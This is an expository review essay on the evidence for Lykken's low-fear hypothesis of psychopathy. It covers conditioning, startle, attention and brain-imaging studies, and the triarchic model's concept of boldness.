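After five shocks, no measurement of sweating could separate 0.41 from 0.42. After twenty, the slow learner is most of the way to normal, while the person who minds less has stopped at half the normal level. A slow learner would eventually learn if his parents kept punishing him, but repetition would never bring the other child past 0.50, so his parents would have to find a penalty he minded more. Lykken's fearless child is closer to the one who minds less. Researchers can't simply run longer experiments to tell the two apart, because people get used to shocks and sweat less as the session goes on.

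Birbaumer's offenders could report which face meant pain, but their palms stayed dry, which suggests a third possibility. Suppose a psychopathic man learns as much as anyone else, so that V reaches 0.83, but his body expresses only half of it. His skin response would then correspond to about 0.42, the same figure again.

It fits their other ratings less well, because the offenders did not come to dislike the face either. Their correct reports rule out a plain failure to notice the pattern, but they do not settle whether the offenders minded the pain less or only showed less, since someone can be certain that pain is coming and not much mind. There is some independent evidence for minding less. *Psychophysiological Investigation of Psychopathy* cites Hare's 1972 finding that prisoners with strong psychopathic features had weaker skin responses to an injection, and later studies in which high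 scorers from the general population tolerated more pain. Ogloff's prisoners are evidence against it, because they found the noise as intense as anyone did.

### Normal conditioning in a Wisconsin prison

Schultz, Balderston and colleagues (2016), in *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning*, ran an experiment that was better in several respects and got a very different result. All 50 men came from the same prison. Nineteen had checklist scores of 30 or more, and the other 31 scored 20 or less. Each man lay in a scanner and watched two abstract patterns, one of which always ended in a half-second shock near the ankle. Throughout five trials he moved a cursor along a scale from 0 to 100 to show how sure he was that a shock was coming.

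The men quickly learned to tell the two patterns apart, and on average their expectation was 53 points higher for the dangerous one. The psychopathic men as a group did not sweat significantly less than the other men in response to the dangerous pattern, and their left amygdala response differed more between the two patterns, by about one standard deviation.

Schultz and colleagues then divided the men by their scores on an anxiety questionnaire. The ten calm psychopaths, classed as primary, tended to have larger skin responses to the dangerous pattern than the nine anxious ones, classed as secondary. The team concluded that primary psychopaths show normal fear, and that secondary psychopaths may account for the older findings. Lykken had found nearly the reverse, with his neurotic sociopaths sweating more at the buzzer than his primary ones.

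There are good reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. The difference in sweating between the ten and the nine fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .068), although the wider pattern across all four groups passed it. The amygdala result depends partly on the comparison group. Healthy people usually show an amygdala response to the dangerous pattern, but the non-psychopathic prisoners showed no significant response, so a difference from them is weak evidence of strong fear. Finally, the questionnaire measures general anxiety, and Frick and colleagues found practically no relation between trait anxiety and fearlessness in children, so the calmness of the "primary" men does not show that they were fearless.

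Schultz and colleagues increased the shock until each man rated it 10 out of 10, meaning painful but tolerable. This is a sensible way to make the learning comparable, but a man who minded a given shock less would have ended up with a stronger one, which would push his L back towards everyone else's. The procedure could therefore hide the kind of deficit Lykken proposed. The experiment counts mainly against slow learning, because a slow learner would have been far behind after five trials. Schultz and colleagues suggested that the men responded normally because the patterns were at the centre of their attention.

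Researchers have not settled the matter since. *The impact of psychopathic traits on anxiety-related behaviors* (2024) describes the evidence on anxiety in psychopathy as mixed, and attributes this partly to the overlap between anxiety and fear. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* (2025) reports that most studies of conditioning and related measures support Lykken, but that proponents of attention-based theories now dispute whether the deficit is emotional. *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women* (2026) suggests that several separate processes may be involved. None of the three repeated the conditioning experiments. A replication would need much larger groups than the originals. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation requires about 64 people in each group, and the studies from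 Birbaumer's to Schultz's had between 10 and 31.

### Conditioning at three and crime at twenty-three

Tests on adult offenders also cannot show whether the weak fear responses or the offending came first. Years of fighting, drugs and prison might dull an offender's reactions to a buzzer. Gao, Raine and colleagues (2010), in *Association of Poor Childhood Fear Conditioning and Adult Crime*, avoided this problem by using data from Mauritius, where researchers had tested 1,795 children at the age of three. The children heard different tones, one of them followed by an unpleasant noise, while electrodes on their fingers recorded sweating.

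Twenty years later the team found 137 of the children in court records. ABC News, in *'Fearless' 3-Year-Olds Might Be Tomorrow's Criminals*, reported that 131 of these offenders were male and that their crimes involved property, drugs, violence and driving. Gao and colleagues compared them with 274 others from the same cohort who had no criminal record, matched for sex, ethnicity and social adversity. The future offenders had shown weaker conditioning at three. *Born to Be Criminal?*, Sterzer's (2010) editorial on the study, noted that on average they had shown none, since their skin responded about equally to the two sounds. A related paper by Gao, Raine and colleagues (2009), *Reduced Electrodermal Fear Conditioning from Ages 3 to 8 Years*, linked weak conditioning over those years to aggression at eight.

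A conviction at twenty cannot have caused poor conditioning at three, so this is stronger evidence than any comparison of adult prisoners. Something earlier could still have caused both, such as nutrition, parenting or the mother's stress during the child's infancy, which Sterzer mentions and the study did not measure systematically. The result therefore does not show that weak conditioning is inborn, and Lykken's claim about temperament requires that it is.

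The test also could not be used to pick out future criminals, because the 137 offenders were less than 8 per cent of the cohort. Even if weak conditioning doubled a child's risk, about 85 per cent of the children with weak conditioning would grow up without a criminal record.

Criminal convictions are also a poor measure of psychopathy. A conviction for a drug or driving offence is little evidence of whether a person feels guilt or can love anybody, and some psychopathic people are never convicted of anything. Lykken thought most criminals had fairly normal temperaments but had been badly parented. If he was right, most of the 137 offenders should have conditioned normally as children, and the group average should have been only a little low. The deficit found in the group seems larger than his theory predicts.

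*Early temperamental and psychophysiological precursors of adult psychopathic personality* (Glenn and colleagues, 2007) followed 335 children from the age of three to twenty-eight, when they filled in a psychopathy questionnaire by Hare. The high scorers had been less fearful and more sociable at three, as Lykken would have predicted. But they had also sweated more in response to sounds, when the researchers had expected them to sweat less. These were reactions to the sounds themselves, so they do not directly contradict the Mauritian conditioning result, but they do show that a child who behaves fearlessly does not necessarily sweat little.

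### Shock, disapproval and loss

Lykken was interested in sweating because he took it as a sign of the fear that stops people from repeating their mistakes. The maze experiment tested more directly whether psychopaths repeat them. When Stanley Schachter and Bibb Latané repeated it in 1964, they first injected each participant with a placebo on one occasion and adrenaline on another. Adrenaline is a hormone that speeds the heart and produces several of the bodily signs of fear. After the placebo, the psychopathic prisoners hardly learned to avoid the levers that gave shocks. After the adrenaline, they avoided them well, while the comparison group did not improve.

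If raising psychopaths' arousal with an injection helps them learn to avoid pain, that is hard to explain by a low learning rate alone, and easier to explain if their bodies express fear too weakly. But the injection raises arousal for the whole session, at safe and dangerous levers alike, so a man can't tell from the added arousal alone which lever to avoid. It might have magnified a small unease that he already felt at the dangerous levers, or just made him more alert. Schachter and Latané instead thought that psychopaths' bodies react to so many things that the reaction no longer carries any particular meaning, and only an unusually strong one feels like fear. On that account, a psychopath may have plenty of arousal, and the problem is how he interprets it.

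Schmauk's 1970 maze experiment raises a harder problem for Lykken. Psychopathic subjects failed to avoid shocks and disapproval but did avoid losing money. Under the learning rule, a low k should slow learning whatever the penalty, unless k itself varies with the penalty. Schmauk's subjects learned at a normal pace when money was at stake, so slow learning is a poor explanation of their failure with shocks. A separate L for each penalty easily explains the results, with low values for pain and disapproval and an ordinary value for money.

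The result also counts against a general deficit of fear, unless people can avoid harm without apprehension. Perhaps psychopaths dread a loss but not pain or a scolding, and the deficit covers only certain harms. Or perhaps they avoided the loss without dread, because they wanted the money and worked out how to keep it. That would damage Lykken's claim about learning, in which fear is what restrains people. The result also poses some difficulty for Fowles's version, because the inhibition system is supposed to respond to the loss of an expected reward as well as to punishment.

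A defender of Lykken could reply that the penalties were not equally bad. Prisoners have little money, so losing some may have mattered more to them than a brief shock. A fair test would first find a shock and a sum of money that each person disliked equally, much as Lykken's questionnaire paired unpleasant activities. Even then, the defender would have to explain why the penalties that parents use most, pain and disapproval, are the ones that fail. The defender could do so by dropping the claim that low fear is general, since Lykken's account requires only that ordinary punishment does not work on the child.

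Later work suggests that losses do not always restrain psychopaths either. James Blair and colleagues (2004) used a computer game in which choices won or lost varying numbers of points. Psychopathic offenders made more losing choices than the comparison group. The comparison group made fewer of these errors when the loss was larger, but the psychopathic offenders made about as many whether the loss was large or small. The size of a possible gain influenced both groups alike, so the offenders were not indifferent to points. In the learning rule, their L rose with the size of a reward but not with the size of a penalty.

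The results from Blair's offenders thus seem to contradict those from Schmauk's, who were careful with their money, but a difference between the tasks may explain this. In a maze like Lykken's, a wrong lever never brings any profit, so players give up nothing by avoiding a fine. In Blair's game, players had to hold back from some choices while chasing gains from others. Psychopathic people may be able to avoid a loss only when no reward tempts them. To check this, researchers would have to give the same people both kinds of task, with shocks as well as money.

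## Detecting a threat and feeling afraid

Dry palms show that a man is not very aroused, but not necessarily that he lacks fear. Christopher Patrick, Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang (1993) therefore measured the startle blink. They used interviews and case files to sort 54 men in custody for sexual offences into psychopathic, non-psychopathic and mixed groups. Each man looked at pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures while sudden bursts of noise made him blink.

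The non-psychopathic and mixed groups blinked as college students do, hardest during the unpleasant pictures and most weakly during the pleasant ones. The psychopathic men blinked more weakly during both pleasant and unpleasant pictures than during neutral ones. An absorbing picture of any kind can weaken the blink, so the unpleasant ones seem to have held these men's interest without putting them on guard.

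The abnormal blink pattern was linked to the affective traits in Factor 1 but not to antisocial behaviour as such. This fits Lykken's hypothesis, since he never claimed that criminals in general lack fear. But the blink was the only sign of a deficit. The psychopathic men rated the pictures much as the others did, and other bodily responses, such as sweating, did not differ between the groups. A horrible picture also poses no danger to the person looking at it, so this was a less direct test of fear than a countdown to a shock.

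A similar pattern appears outside prison. Buckels, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy*, measured blinks in ordinary people looking at images. In the second of their two studies, unpleasant images strengthened the blink less in people who scored higher on psychopathy, sadism, and related traits such as callousness and risk-taking. But these people also tended to blink more weakly whatever the image, so part of the difference may be that a loud noise startles them less.

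### The reaction and the feeling

A car swerves into a driver's lane, and she brakes before she has time to think. Her heart pounds, and a moment later she feels terrified. The braking and the terror usually go together, but either could happen without the other.

Hoppenbrouwers, Bulten and Brazil (2016) based their review of the psychopathy research on this difference. They separated the automatic processes of detecting a threat and responding to it with the body from the conscious experience of being afraid. They concluded that most researchers had used the word "fear" for all of these, whichever one they had measured.

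The distinction owes much to the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who argued that detecting a threat is not yet fear, although it triggers brain responses that later contribute to the feeling. Marsh, in *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?*, instead defines fear as the state that accompanies the anticipation of something aversive and promotes avoidance and escape. Avoidance is therefore good evidence of fear under Marsh's definition, but under LeDoux's a person might be afraid without avoiding anything, so an experimenter would have to ask whether they felt afraid.

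When Hoppenbrouwers, Bulten and Brazil sorted the studies this way and pooled the results, they found evidence that psychopathic people are worse at detecting threats and respond to them less. They thought the evidence that psychopathic people feel less fear was much weaker, and rejected the older view that psychopaths are fearless in general.

Few researchers had asked about felt fear, so the weak case for a deficit does not show that felt fear is normal. In *Fearless but anxious?*, Hofmann, Schneider and Mokros (2021) found seventeen suitable studies of how people high in psychopathic traits consciously experience fear or anxiety. These gave some evidence that the feelings are weaker in primary psychopathy, whereas they seemed fairly intact in secondary psychopathy, as Lykken would expect. However, the researchers compared the studies in words without calculating an average effect, and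 they warned that the studies had defined and measured fear too inconsistently for firm conclusions. The review also covers anxiety, so only part of its evidence concerns fear.

Hofmann and colleagues noted that people high in primary psychopathy may appraise the feeling of fear more positively. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* reports experimental evidence of such enjoyment of fear. People with more psychopathic traits were more willing to approach frightening things and judged them more favourably.

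Enjoying fear would also make punishment ineffective, but for a different reason from the one Lykken gave. If a boy feels his heart race as he reaches for his mother's purse, and likes the feeling, his fear gives him no reason to stop. Taken alone, this idea predicts an ordinary bodily reaction to threat, which the conditioning and countdown experiments mostly did not find. The two ideas could be combined, though. People often enjoy mild fear but seldom enjoy strong fear, so a boy with a weak reaction to threat might enjoy something that would frighten his brother.

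Felt fear is hard to study because only the person who feels it can report it. Among their fourteen violent offenders, Veit and colleagues found that the men whose skin responses showed the weakest conditioning rated the dangerous face as more unpleasant than the safe one. One possible explanation they gave is that these men mimicked the ratings they thought an ordinary person would give. If so, normal ratings from psychopathic prisoners are weak evidence that they feel fear. But researchers who accept this explanation too readily can dismiss any rating that contradicts their theory, and with only fourteen men, the result may be due to chance.

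*An analysis of conscious fear and automatic threat response in psychopathy*, a University of Alabama thesis, measured both kinds of fear in the same people, 64 men and women in a county jail, by recording their skin conductance, heart rate and reported feelings. Total psychopathy scores had almost no relation to either kind of fear. A sample of 64 has only an even chance of detecting a correlation of .25, so the result rules out a large deficit but not a modest one.

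How much this matters to Lykken's hypothesis depends on whether the boy has to consciously feel uneasy near the purse. If he does, evidence that psychopaths feel normal fear would badly damage the hypothesis, because the boy would have everything he needs in order to learn. If the automatic reaction can restrain him without his noticing it, the hypothesis requires only that this reaction be weak in psychopaths, and what he says about his feelings is irrelevant. None of Lykken's 1957 tests measured how afraid anyone felt.

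### Callous offenders and antisocial ones

The best estimate of the automatic deficit in offenders comes from Kozhuharova, Dickson and colleagues (2019), in *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy*. They pooled studies of male offenders in which trained raters scored psychopathy and researchers recorded a bodily response to threat, such as the startle blink or skin conductance. They included only studies that analysed the two factors of psychopathy separately.

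Across twelve studies of 1,112 men, those with higher Factor 1 scores, which reflect callous and manipulative traits, tended to react less to threat. The correlation was -.22, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from -.28 to -.17. Factor 2, which covers antisocial and impulsive traits, had almost no correlation with the response to threat (-.005) across nine studies of 801 men. The correlation for the total checklist score was only -.05, and both this and the Factor 2 result could easily have been chance.

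A correlation of -.22 accounts for about 5 per cent of the differences between men. If someone picked two of these offenders at random, the one with the higher Factor 1 score would have the weaker reaction about 57 times in 100. The correlation is far too small for anyone to diagnose psychopathy from a blink, or to treat weak threat reactions as the whole explanation of callousness.

The figure for the total score affects how other experiments should be read. Offenders can reach the conventional cut-off of 30 in different ways, and one who reaches it partly through a long, chaotic criminal record may react to threats as strongly as anybody. Researchers who pick their "psychopaths" by total score will include some of these men, so the group's average may show no deficit. This could be why the Alabama thesis found so little. The figure also means that "psychopaths have a weak response to threat"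 is close to false for offenders as a whole, if "psychopaths" means everyone the checklist identifies.

Kozhuharova and colleagues found no sign that researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished, though a test for this is weak with only twelve studies. The plain correlation may be somewhat weaker than -.22, because some of the pooled figures came from analyses that held other scores constant. Removing the overlap with antisocial behaviour tends to strengthen the relation with callousness, as it did for anxiety in Frick's clinic children. Hoppenbrouwers, Bulten and Brazil had found no significant relation when they analysed each factor separately, but they had included students and other non-offenders who rated themselves.

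*Emotional modulation of the pupil response in psychopathy* found the same difference between the factors by measuring the pupil, which widens with emotional arousal. People with high Factor 1 scores showed a smaller pupil response to negative images and angry faces, but responded normally to pleasant ones. Factor 2 made no difference. The deficit appeared only in the first two seconds after the picture, so these people may have reacted slowly and then caught up. A general weakness in responding to threat does not explain why emotional sounds produced no deficit.

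### Attention to the threat

Joseph Newman, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, thought Lykken's followers had misread results like these. According to his response modulation hypothesis, psychopathic people who are pursuing a goal fail to shift attention to anything outside it, including threats. In an early test by Newman and David Kosson (1986), psychopathic prisoners were poor at avoiding punished responses when they were also trying to win rewards, but did as well as other prisoners when avoiding punishment was the only aim. The hypothesis would explain why the results of Schmauk's maze and Blair's game conflict.

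In *Attention moderates the fearlessness of psychopathic offenders*, Newman, Curtin and colleagues (2010) tested the two theories against each other. They showed 125 prisoners a series of red and green letters and told them that a shock might follow a red one. In one condition, the prisoners pressed a button to report the colour, so they had to attend to the sign of danger. In the others, they had to attend to something else about the letters, such as whether each was a capital. The colour was just as visible and red still signalled a possible shock, but they did not need the colour for the task. Throughout the session, the researchers played bursts of noise to make the prisoners blink and measured how much the threat of a shock strengthened the blink.

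When the prisoners were reporting the colour, those with high psychopathy scores had a normal startle response to the threat. When they were attending to something else, the response was weaker in men with high scores. The team found much the same results using Factor 1 scores instead of total scores.

If a man were born without the capacity for a normal defensive reaction, changing which feature of a letter he reports should not restore it. The experiment suggests that the capacity is present but that a threat does not trigger it while he is attending to something else. This could also explain why felt fear can look normal when automatic reactions look weak, since asking a prisoner how afraid he feels directs his attention to the threat.

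*Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders* (Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman, 2011) repeated the test on 87 other prisoners and varied whether the sign of danger or the task information came first. Psychopathic prisoners showed the deficit only when they had settled on another goal before the sign of danger appeared. When the sign of danger came first, they reacted normally, even though the task concerned something else.

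A defender of Lykken could reply that the apparently normal reaction may have been slightly weaker than normal. A study of 125 people would detect a correlation of -.22 only about seven times in ten, so it could have missed a deficit of the usual size in the colour condition. Lykken also never said that primary psychopaths have no fear, and asking a man to name the danger over and over, with electrodes attached to him, may be a strong enough reminder to frighten even people with little fear.

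A defender of the low-fear hypothesis could also reply that fear helps direct attention. Most people can't concentrate on their work when they smell smoke, because the smell alarms them. If the alarm is weak, it won't interrupt what the person is doing, and he will seem to have an attention problem. This could explain the second experiment too, since a weak alarm might still register if it comes before there is anything to interrupt. On this view, Newman found the conditions under which low fear can be observed and mistook them for its cause.

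Testing this requires a task with no threat in it. If low fear is the cause, psychopathic people should notice harmless interruptions as well as anyone. *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, a meta-analysis of 94 samples with 7,340 participants, found an attentional deficit in emotionally neutral tasks as well as emotional ones, which a theory about fear does not predict. However, the average correlation was only .20, results varied a good deal with the task and the questionnaire, and there were signs that studies with favourable results may have been more likely to be published. The deficit was also associated with both dimensions of psychopathy, whereas the weak response to threat in offenders was associated with Factor 1 alone. A general attentional deficit does not easily explain that difference, so both theories may be partly right.

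Testing how people respond to threats before they can attend to them would also help to separate the theories. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Fear Deficit a Harbinger of Future Psychopaths?* describes such a test by the psychologists Patrick Sylvers, Patricia Brennan and Scott Lilienfeld, who studied boys from the Atlanta area who were often in trouble at home and school. The boys saw moving shapes, which draw the brain's attention, with one eye while a face faded in before the other. People usually notice a fearful face sooner than a neutral or happy one here. The more callous and unemotional the boys were, the slower they were to react to the fearful faces. Sylvers argued that the difference arises before attention comes into play, so the problem cannot be one of attention alone.

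The evidence from adults is mixed. Hoppenbrouwers, Munneke and colleagues (2017), in *Fearful Faces do Not Lead to Faster Attentional Deployment*, concluded that fearful faces do not speed up attention in people with elevated psychopathic traits, which agrees with Sylvers. But *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* timed 64 offenders' responses to faces and found no problem specific to fear. The data were about six times more likely if checklist scores were unrelated to the effect of a fearful face than if they were related. Callous boys were also slow to notice disgusted faces, and Sylvers suggested that the problem might be in handling several kinds of threat. A fearful face is also an indirect threat, because it shows that somebody else is afraid.

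The two theories may predict much the same behavior in a child. The boy at the purse takes the money whether his fear is weak or his focus on the coins keeps a strong fear from affecting him. The theories differ on what his parents could do. If Newman is right, the boy would hold back if he were reminded of the punishment as he reached out. On Lykken's account, a reminder would help less, because there is less fear for it to arouse. Neither of Newman's experiments shows whether the trait is inborn, and a narrow focus of attention could be as much a matter of temperament as fearlessness is.

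### The amygdala and the missing null results

Many researchers believed that the amygdala was the source of low fear. It fitted the theory well because damage to it impairs fear conditioning in animals and people, and small scanning studies like the one by Birbaumer's team had found little activity there in psychopathic offenders.

Philip Deming, Mickela Heilicher and Michael Koenigs (2022) reviewed the MRI studies of psychopathy to see how reliable these findings were. Most studies reported no relation between psychopathy and the structure or activity of the amygdala, even during tasks that should have engaged it. Studies with fewer participants were more likely to find reduced activity. When researchers reported reduced activity "in the amygdala", the point where the reduction was greatest usually lay outside it. The limits of MRI may partly explain these problems, since the amygdala is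 small and lies in a part of the head where the signal is easily distorted.

The evidence for other brain regions is little stronger. *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy* (Deming and Koenigs, 2020) combined 25 studies of brain activity and found that the most consistent difference in psychopathy was increased activity, mainly in regions along the midline of the cortex. Researchers had also suspected the medial frontal cortex, because injuries there can leave people impulsive and irresponsible, but a later review led by Deming (2024) again found mostly null results.

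Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, one of Deming's co-authors on that review, draws a harsher conclusion in *What We Still Get Wrong About Psychopaths*, a Nautilus essay adapted from his book *Psychopathy Unmasked*. He argues that no reliable evidence links psychopathy, as the checklist measures it, to any brain abnormality. He and three colleagues found that 64 per cent of the 791 results in 38 studies of brain structure were null. In 45 review articles from the same years, an average of only 9 per cent of the results mentioned were null, and 19 of the reviews mentioned no null results. The gap was widest for the amygdala, where null results made up less than 3 per cent of those in the reviews but, by a 2022 count that Larsen cites, about 70 per cent of those in the original studies.

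He suspects "spin", making findings look better than they are, though he allows that some reviewers may have missed the null results by honest mistake. *Psychopathy: Neurohype and Its Consequences* (2021) had already found the same omission among writers who advise courts. The omission is serious there because a judge who reads that a defendant's brain is abnormal may sentence him differently.

Larsen has shown convincingly that the reviews misled their readers. It is less clear that the underlying effects are absent, because small studies often miss real differences. If a brain measure correlated with psychopathy at -.22 and each study tested 40 people, about 73 per cent of the studies would report a null result. If there were no correlation, about 95 per cent would. A count of 64 per cent null results therefore does not prove that the effects are absent, though selective reporting in the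 original studies would also lower the count.

Larsen's better argument is that the significant results often point in opposite directions. If the real correlation is -.22, a study of 40 people will almost never find a significant positive one, so the conflicting results suggest that something else produced many of them. He mentions drug use, medication and head injuries, all common among prisoners.

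None of this directly refutes the low-fear hypothesis, because Lykken stated it without naming a part of the brain, and a person's blink could be weak for reasons that no scanner has detected. But Larsen's criticism goes beyond scans. In a passage that Cooperman (2026) quotes in *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?*, he writes that experiments have refuted or failed to support virtually every claim about psychopathy, including the claim of shallow emotion, which he says conflicts with measurements such as skin conductance and heart rate.

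The evidence on threat partly contradicts him. The pooled correlation with Factor 1 is small, but its confidence interval is well away from zero, and the results of the twelve studies varied about as much as chance would produce. The evidence supports him better on people with the diagnosis, since the total score showed practically no relation. Both positions are consistent with the same data, and they differ mainly over whether "psychopathy" should mean the total score, which a court hears about, or the callous traits that are part of it.

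### Regulating the body

Deming and Clare Shaffer have since tried to explain the scattered findings. In *Brain evidence of allostatic and interoceptive dysfunction in psychopathy* (*Aggression and Violent Behavior*, 2026), they propose that the underlying fault is in how the brain senses and regulates the body. The brain monitors the heart, lungs, gut and other organs, which is called interoception. It also prepares these organs for needs that have not yet arisen, which is called allostasis. For example, the heart speeds up just before a race.

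Deming and Shaffer suggest that in psychopathy the regions of the cortex that do this work combine information poorly, so the signals they send to the organs depend too little on the situation. If a man were awaiting a shock, his brain would fail to prepare his body for it, and his palms would stay dry. He would also be worse at picking out what deserves his attention. This one fault would produce both the weak fear Lykken proposed and the narrow attention Newman proposed.

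They cite as evidence brain scans that show differences in activity and in the connections between regions. Dolan (2026), in *What if psychopathic behavior stems from a surprisingly basic physical glitch?*, reports that these differences include damage to the uncinate fasciculus and the cingulum, two bundles of nerve fibres that connect regions important for emotion with regions important for decisions.

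Those scans come from a literature whose reliability is in doubt. Deming told Dolan that MRI findings on psychopathy are "all over the map" and that studies usually fail to replicate one another. He and Shaffer offer two reasons. The system that regulates the body influences activity throughout the brain, so one fault in it could produce different abnormalities in different studies. Different patterns of brain activity can also serve the same function, which biologists call degeneracy, so an average over many people may show no abnormality even if each of them has one.

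Either reason could be true, but both make the theory difficult to refute, since a failure to replicate no longer counts against it. The proposed system also runs from the brainstem to several networks that cover much of the cortex, so randomly scattered differences would often fall inside it. The bodily evidence is inconsistent too. Dolan mentions weaker heart-rate responses before a shock, whereas the hearts of Hare's psychopathic prisoners beat faster than the others' as the noise approached. A fault in regulating the body would have to affect palm sweating but not heart rate, or change the two in different directions.

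Deming wants researchers to study individuals closely in many situations and to directly change the signals from the body, for example by stimulating the vagus nerve, which runs between the brainstem and the organs. That would be a much better test than averaging old scans again. Schachter and Latané's adrenaline injections in 1964 were a crude version of it, and they improved psychopathic prisoners' avoidance of shocks. If a more precise change in bodily signals restored a normal startle response, that would be good evidence that the fear deficit comes from the body's regulation. If the startle response stayed the same, Deming and Shaffer would need another explanation for the deficit.

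### The hypothesis that survives

Several parts of Lykken's original claim have lost support or never had much. Psychopathic people are not fearless in general, and many of them can react normally to a threat they are attending to. The evidence that they feel less afraid than other people is thin, but nobody has measured felt fear well enough to rule out a difference. The amygdala no longer securely explains the weak reaction to threat, and researchers do not know whether that reaction is inborn.

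The deficit is also a matter of degree. *The risks of unconcern* (2024), a review of what happens to people who are insensitive to threat, places those with primary psychopathic traits toward the low end of a continuum that runs through the whole population. Some law-abiding people are at that end as well. Lykken thought of fearfulness this way from the start, but this view leaves open what else a person at the low end must have, or lack, to commit crimes.

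The surviving form of the low-fear hypothesis is that people with the callous and manipulative traits of psychopathy tend to have somewhat weaker automatic reactions to threat, especially when they are focused on something else, so punishment is less likely to restrain them.

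## What boldness is and how it is measured

Psychologists nearly always measure boldness by questionnaire, so how well boldness scores test Lykken's hypothesis depends on whether people who describe themselves as fearless also react weakly to threats.

The concept of boldness came out of an attempt to study psychopathy outside prison. Hare's checklist is hard to use with people who have never been arrested, because they have no case file. As a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, where Lykken worked, Scott Lilienfeld wrote a questionnaire that ordinary people could fill in about themselves and that concentrated on personality rather than crime. He and Brian Andrews published it in 1996 as the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, or PPI.

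### From eight scales to three traits

The PPI has eight subscales, which might reflect a smaller number of underlying traits. Lilienfeld and Watts (2016), in *Fearless Dominance*, describe how Stephen Benning and colleagues investigated this in 2003 with factor analysis, which finds groups of scales on which the same people tend to score high. Three subscales formed one group: Social Potency (skill at influencing people), Stress Immunity (calm under pressure) and Fearlessness (willingness to take risks). Benning's team called the combination fearless dominance.

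Four other subscales make up a second factor, self-centred impulsivity. They cover ruthless selfishness, failure to plan, rebelliousness and blaming others. The eighth subscale, Coldheartedness, fits neither factor, so researchers score it separately.

In 2009 Christopher Patrick, Don Fowles and Robert Krueger proposed the triarchic model, which describes psychopathy in terms of three traits: boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Boldness is close to fearless dominance, and disinhibition is roughly self-centred impulsivity. Meanness resembles Coldheartedness but is more hostile, because it involves exploiting or hurting others as well as not caring about them. The model also includes a theory of how each trait arises.

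| Trait | What it covers | Typical statements, paraphrased | Proposed basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldness | Social assurance, resilience under stress, readiness for risk | "I am good at taking charge"; "Few things frighten me" | A defence system in the brain that reacts weakly to threat |
| Meanness | Little empathy, few close bonds, callous exploitation of others | "I don't care if someone I dislike gets hurt" | A weak capacity for attachment |
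| Disinhibition | Impulsiveness, irresponsibility, poor control of temper | "I have skipped work without telling anyone" | Weak control by the frontal regions of the brain |

Researchers usually measure boldness with the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure, a questionnaire of 58 statements that people rate from 0 (false) to 3 (true). Some statements describe the opposite of the trait being measured, such as avoiding physical danger, so researchers reverse those scores before adding up each scale. The 19 boldness statements give a score from 0 to 57.

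Average scores suggest that boldness is a different sort of trait from meanness and disinhibition. In *As Far as the Eye Can See*, a study of how the pupil responds to emotional material, 104 people averaged about 29 for boldness, 13 for meanness and 14 for disinhibition. That is about half the possible points for boldness but less than a quarter for each of the others. Moderate boldness is ordinary, but someone who got half the points for meanness would be unusually unpleasant.

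Boldness also correlates less with meanness and disinhibition than they do with each other. Meanness and disinhibition correlated at .53 in that study and at .62 in *Dissociable Effects of Psychopathic Traits on Executive Functioning*. Boldness correlated with meanness at .43 in the first study and .29 in the second, and had no reliable relation to disinhibition in either. Cleckley's patients combined the poise of boldness with the recklessness of disinhibition. If these two traits are unrelated, only about one person in a hundred will be in the top tenth for both.

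### An officer, a fraudster and a violent offender

Three invented people show what the scales can tell apart. A bomb-disposal officer works calmly beside a device that could kill her, follows procedure exactly and is devoted to her family. A fraudster charms retired couples out of their savings, plans each step with care and feels nothing for them. The third is a man with several convictions for assault, who worries constantly, loses his temper in seconds and regrets it mainly because of the trouble it brings him. Their scores might look like this:

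| | Boldness | Meanness | Disinhibition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 29 | 13 | 14 | 56 |
| Bomb-disposal officer | 48 | 8 | 7 | 63 |
| Fraudster | 48 | 36 | 20 | 104 |
| Violent, anxious offender | 13 | 35 | 42 | 90 |

The officer is kinder and more careful than most people, but her boldness raises her total score above average. A researcher who used the total to measure psychopathy would count her calmness as a symptom, so the three scales are more informative when kept separate.

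A person can take risks without being bold. For example, an offender might attack a man in front of a policeman because he can't stop himself, then be frightened a minute later of going back to prison. The attack looks fearless, but on the triarchic definition his risk-taking comes from disinhibition.

The definition works less well for the officer and the fraudster, because they could reach the same boldness score in different ways. She might be calm around explosives but dread making a speech, while he might enjoy addressing investors but refuse to climb a ladder. Lilienfeld and Watts acknowledge that the three components of fearless dominance are only modestly correlated. A single inborn weakness of fear should make a person calm both in front of an audience and near a bomb, and Lykken's questionnaire covered both social and physical fear. The modest correlations suggest either that several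 temperaments are involved or that experience changes each kind of fear separately.

### Boldness, self-esteem and narcissism

Psychologists often describe personality by five broad traits, known as the Big Five. Lilienfeld and Watts report that people who score high on fearless dominance tend to be extraverted, low in neuroticism (the tendency to feel unpleasant emotions) and open to new experiences. So boldness may be just a new name for a familiar combination of these traits.

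Still, none of the three is the same as boldness. An extraverted person can love company yet give way in every argument. Someone low in neuroticism may have no wish to lead or to go anywhere dangerous. Boldness also requires assertiveness and a tolerance of danger. But a person can score high on the boldness scale without having all of these traits, since strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

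Self-esteem is harder to separate from boldness. *Psychopathic boldness*, a study of 591 people recruited online, found a large positive correlation between the two, and found that they related to other traits in nearly identical ways. That would be surprising if boldness were mainly insensitivity to danger, because people can think well of themselves and still be terrified of heights.

The subscales may offer an explanation. Costello and colleagues (2018), in *Psychopathy and Pride*, gave 339 American adults a revised version of the PPI and measures of pride and self-esteem. Authentic pride, which comes from effort and achievement, correlated at .64 with the subscale for social influence and .60 with the one for stress immunity, but only .13 with the Fearlessness subscale. Self-esteem showed the same pattern. The overlap is thus mostly with the confident and calm parts of fearless dominance.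 The willingness to face danger, which is the part closest to Lykken's idea, is only weakly related to a good opinion of oneself.

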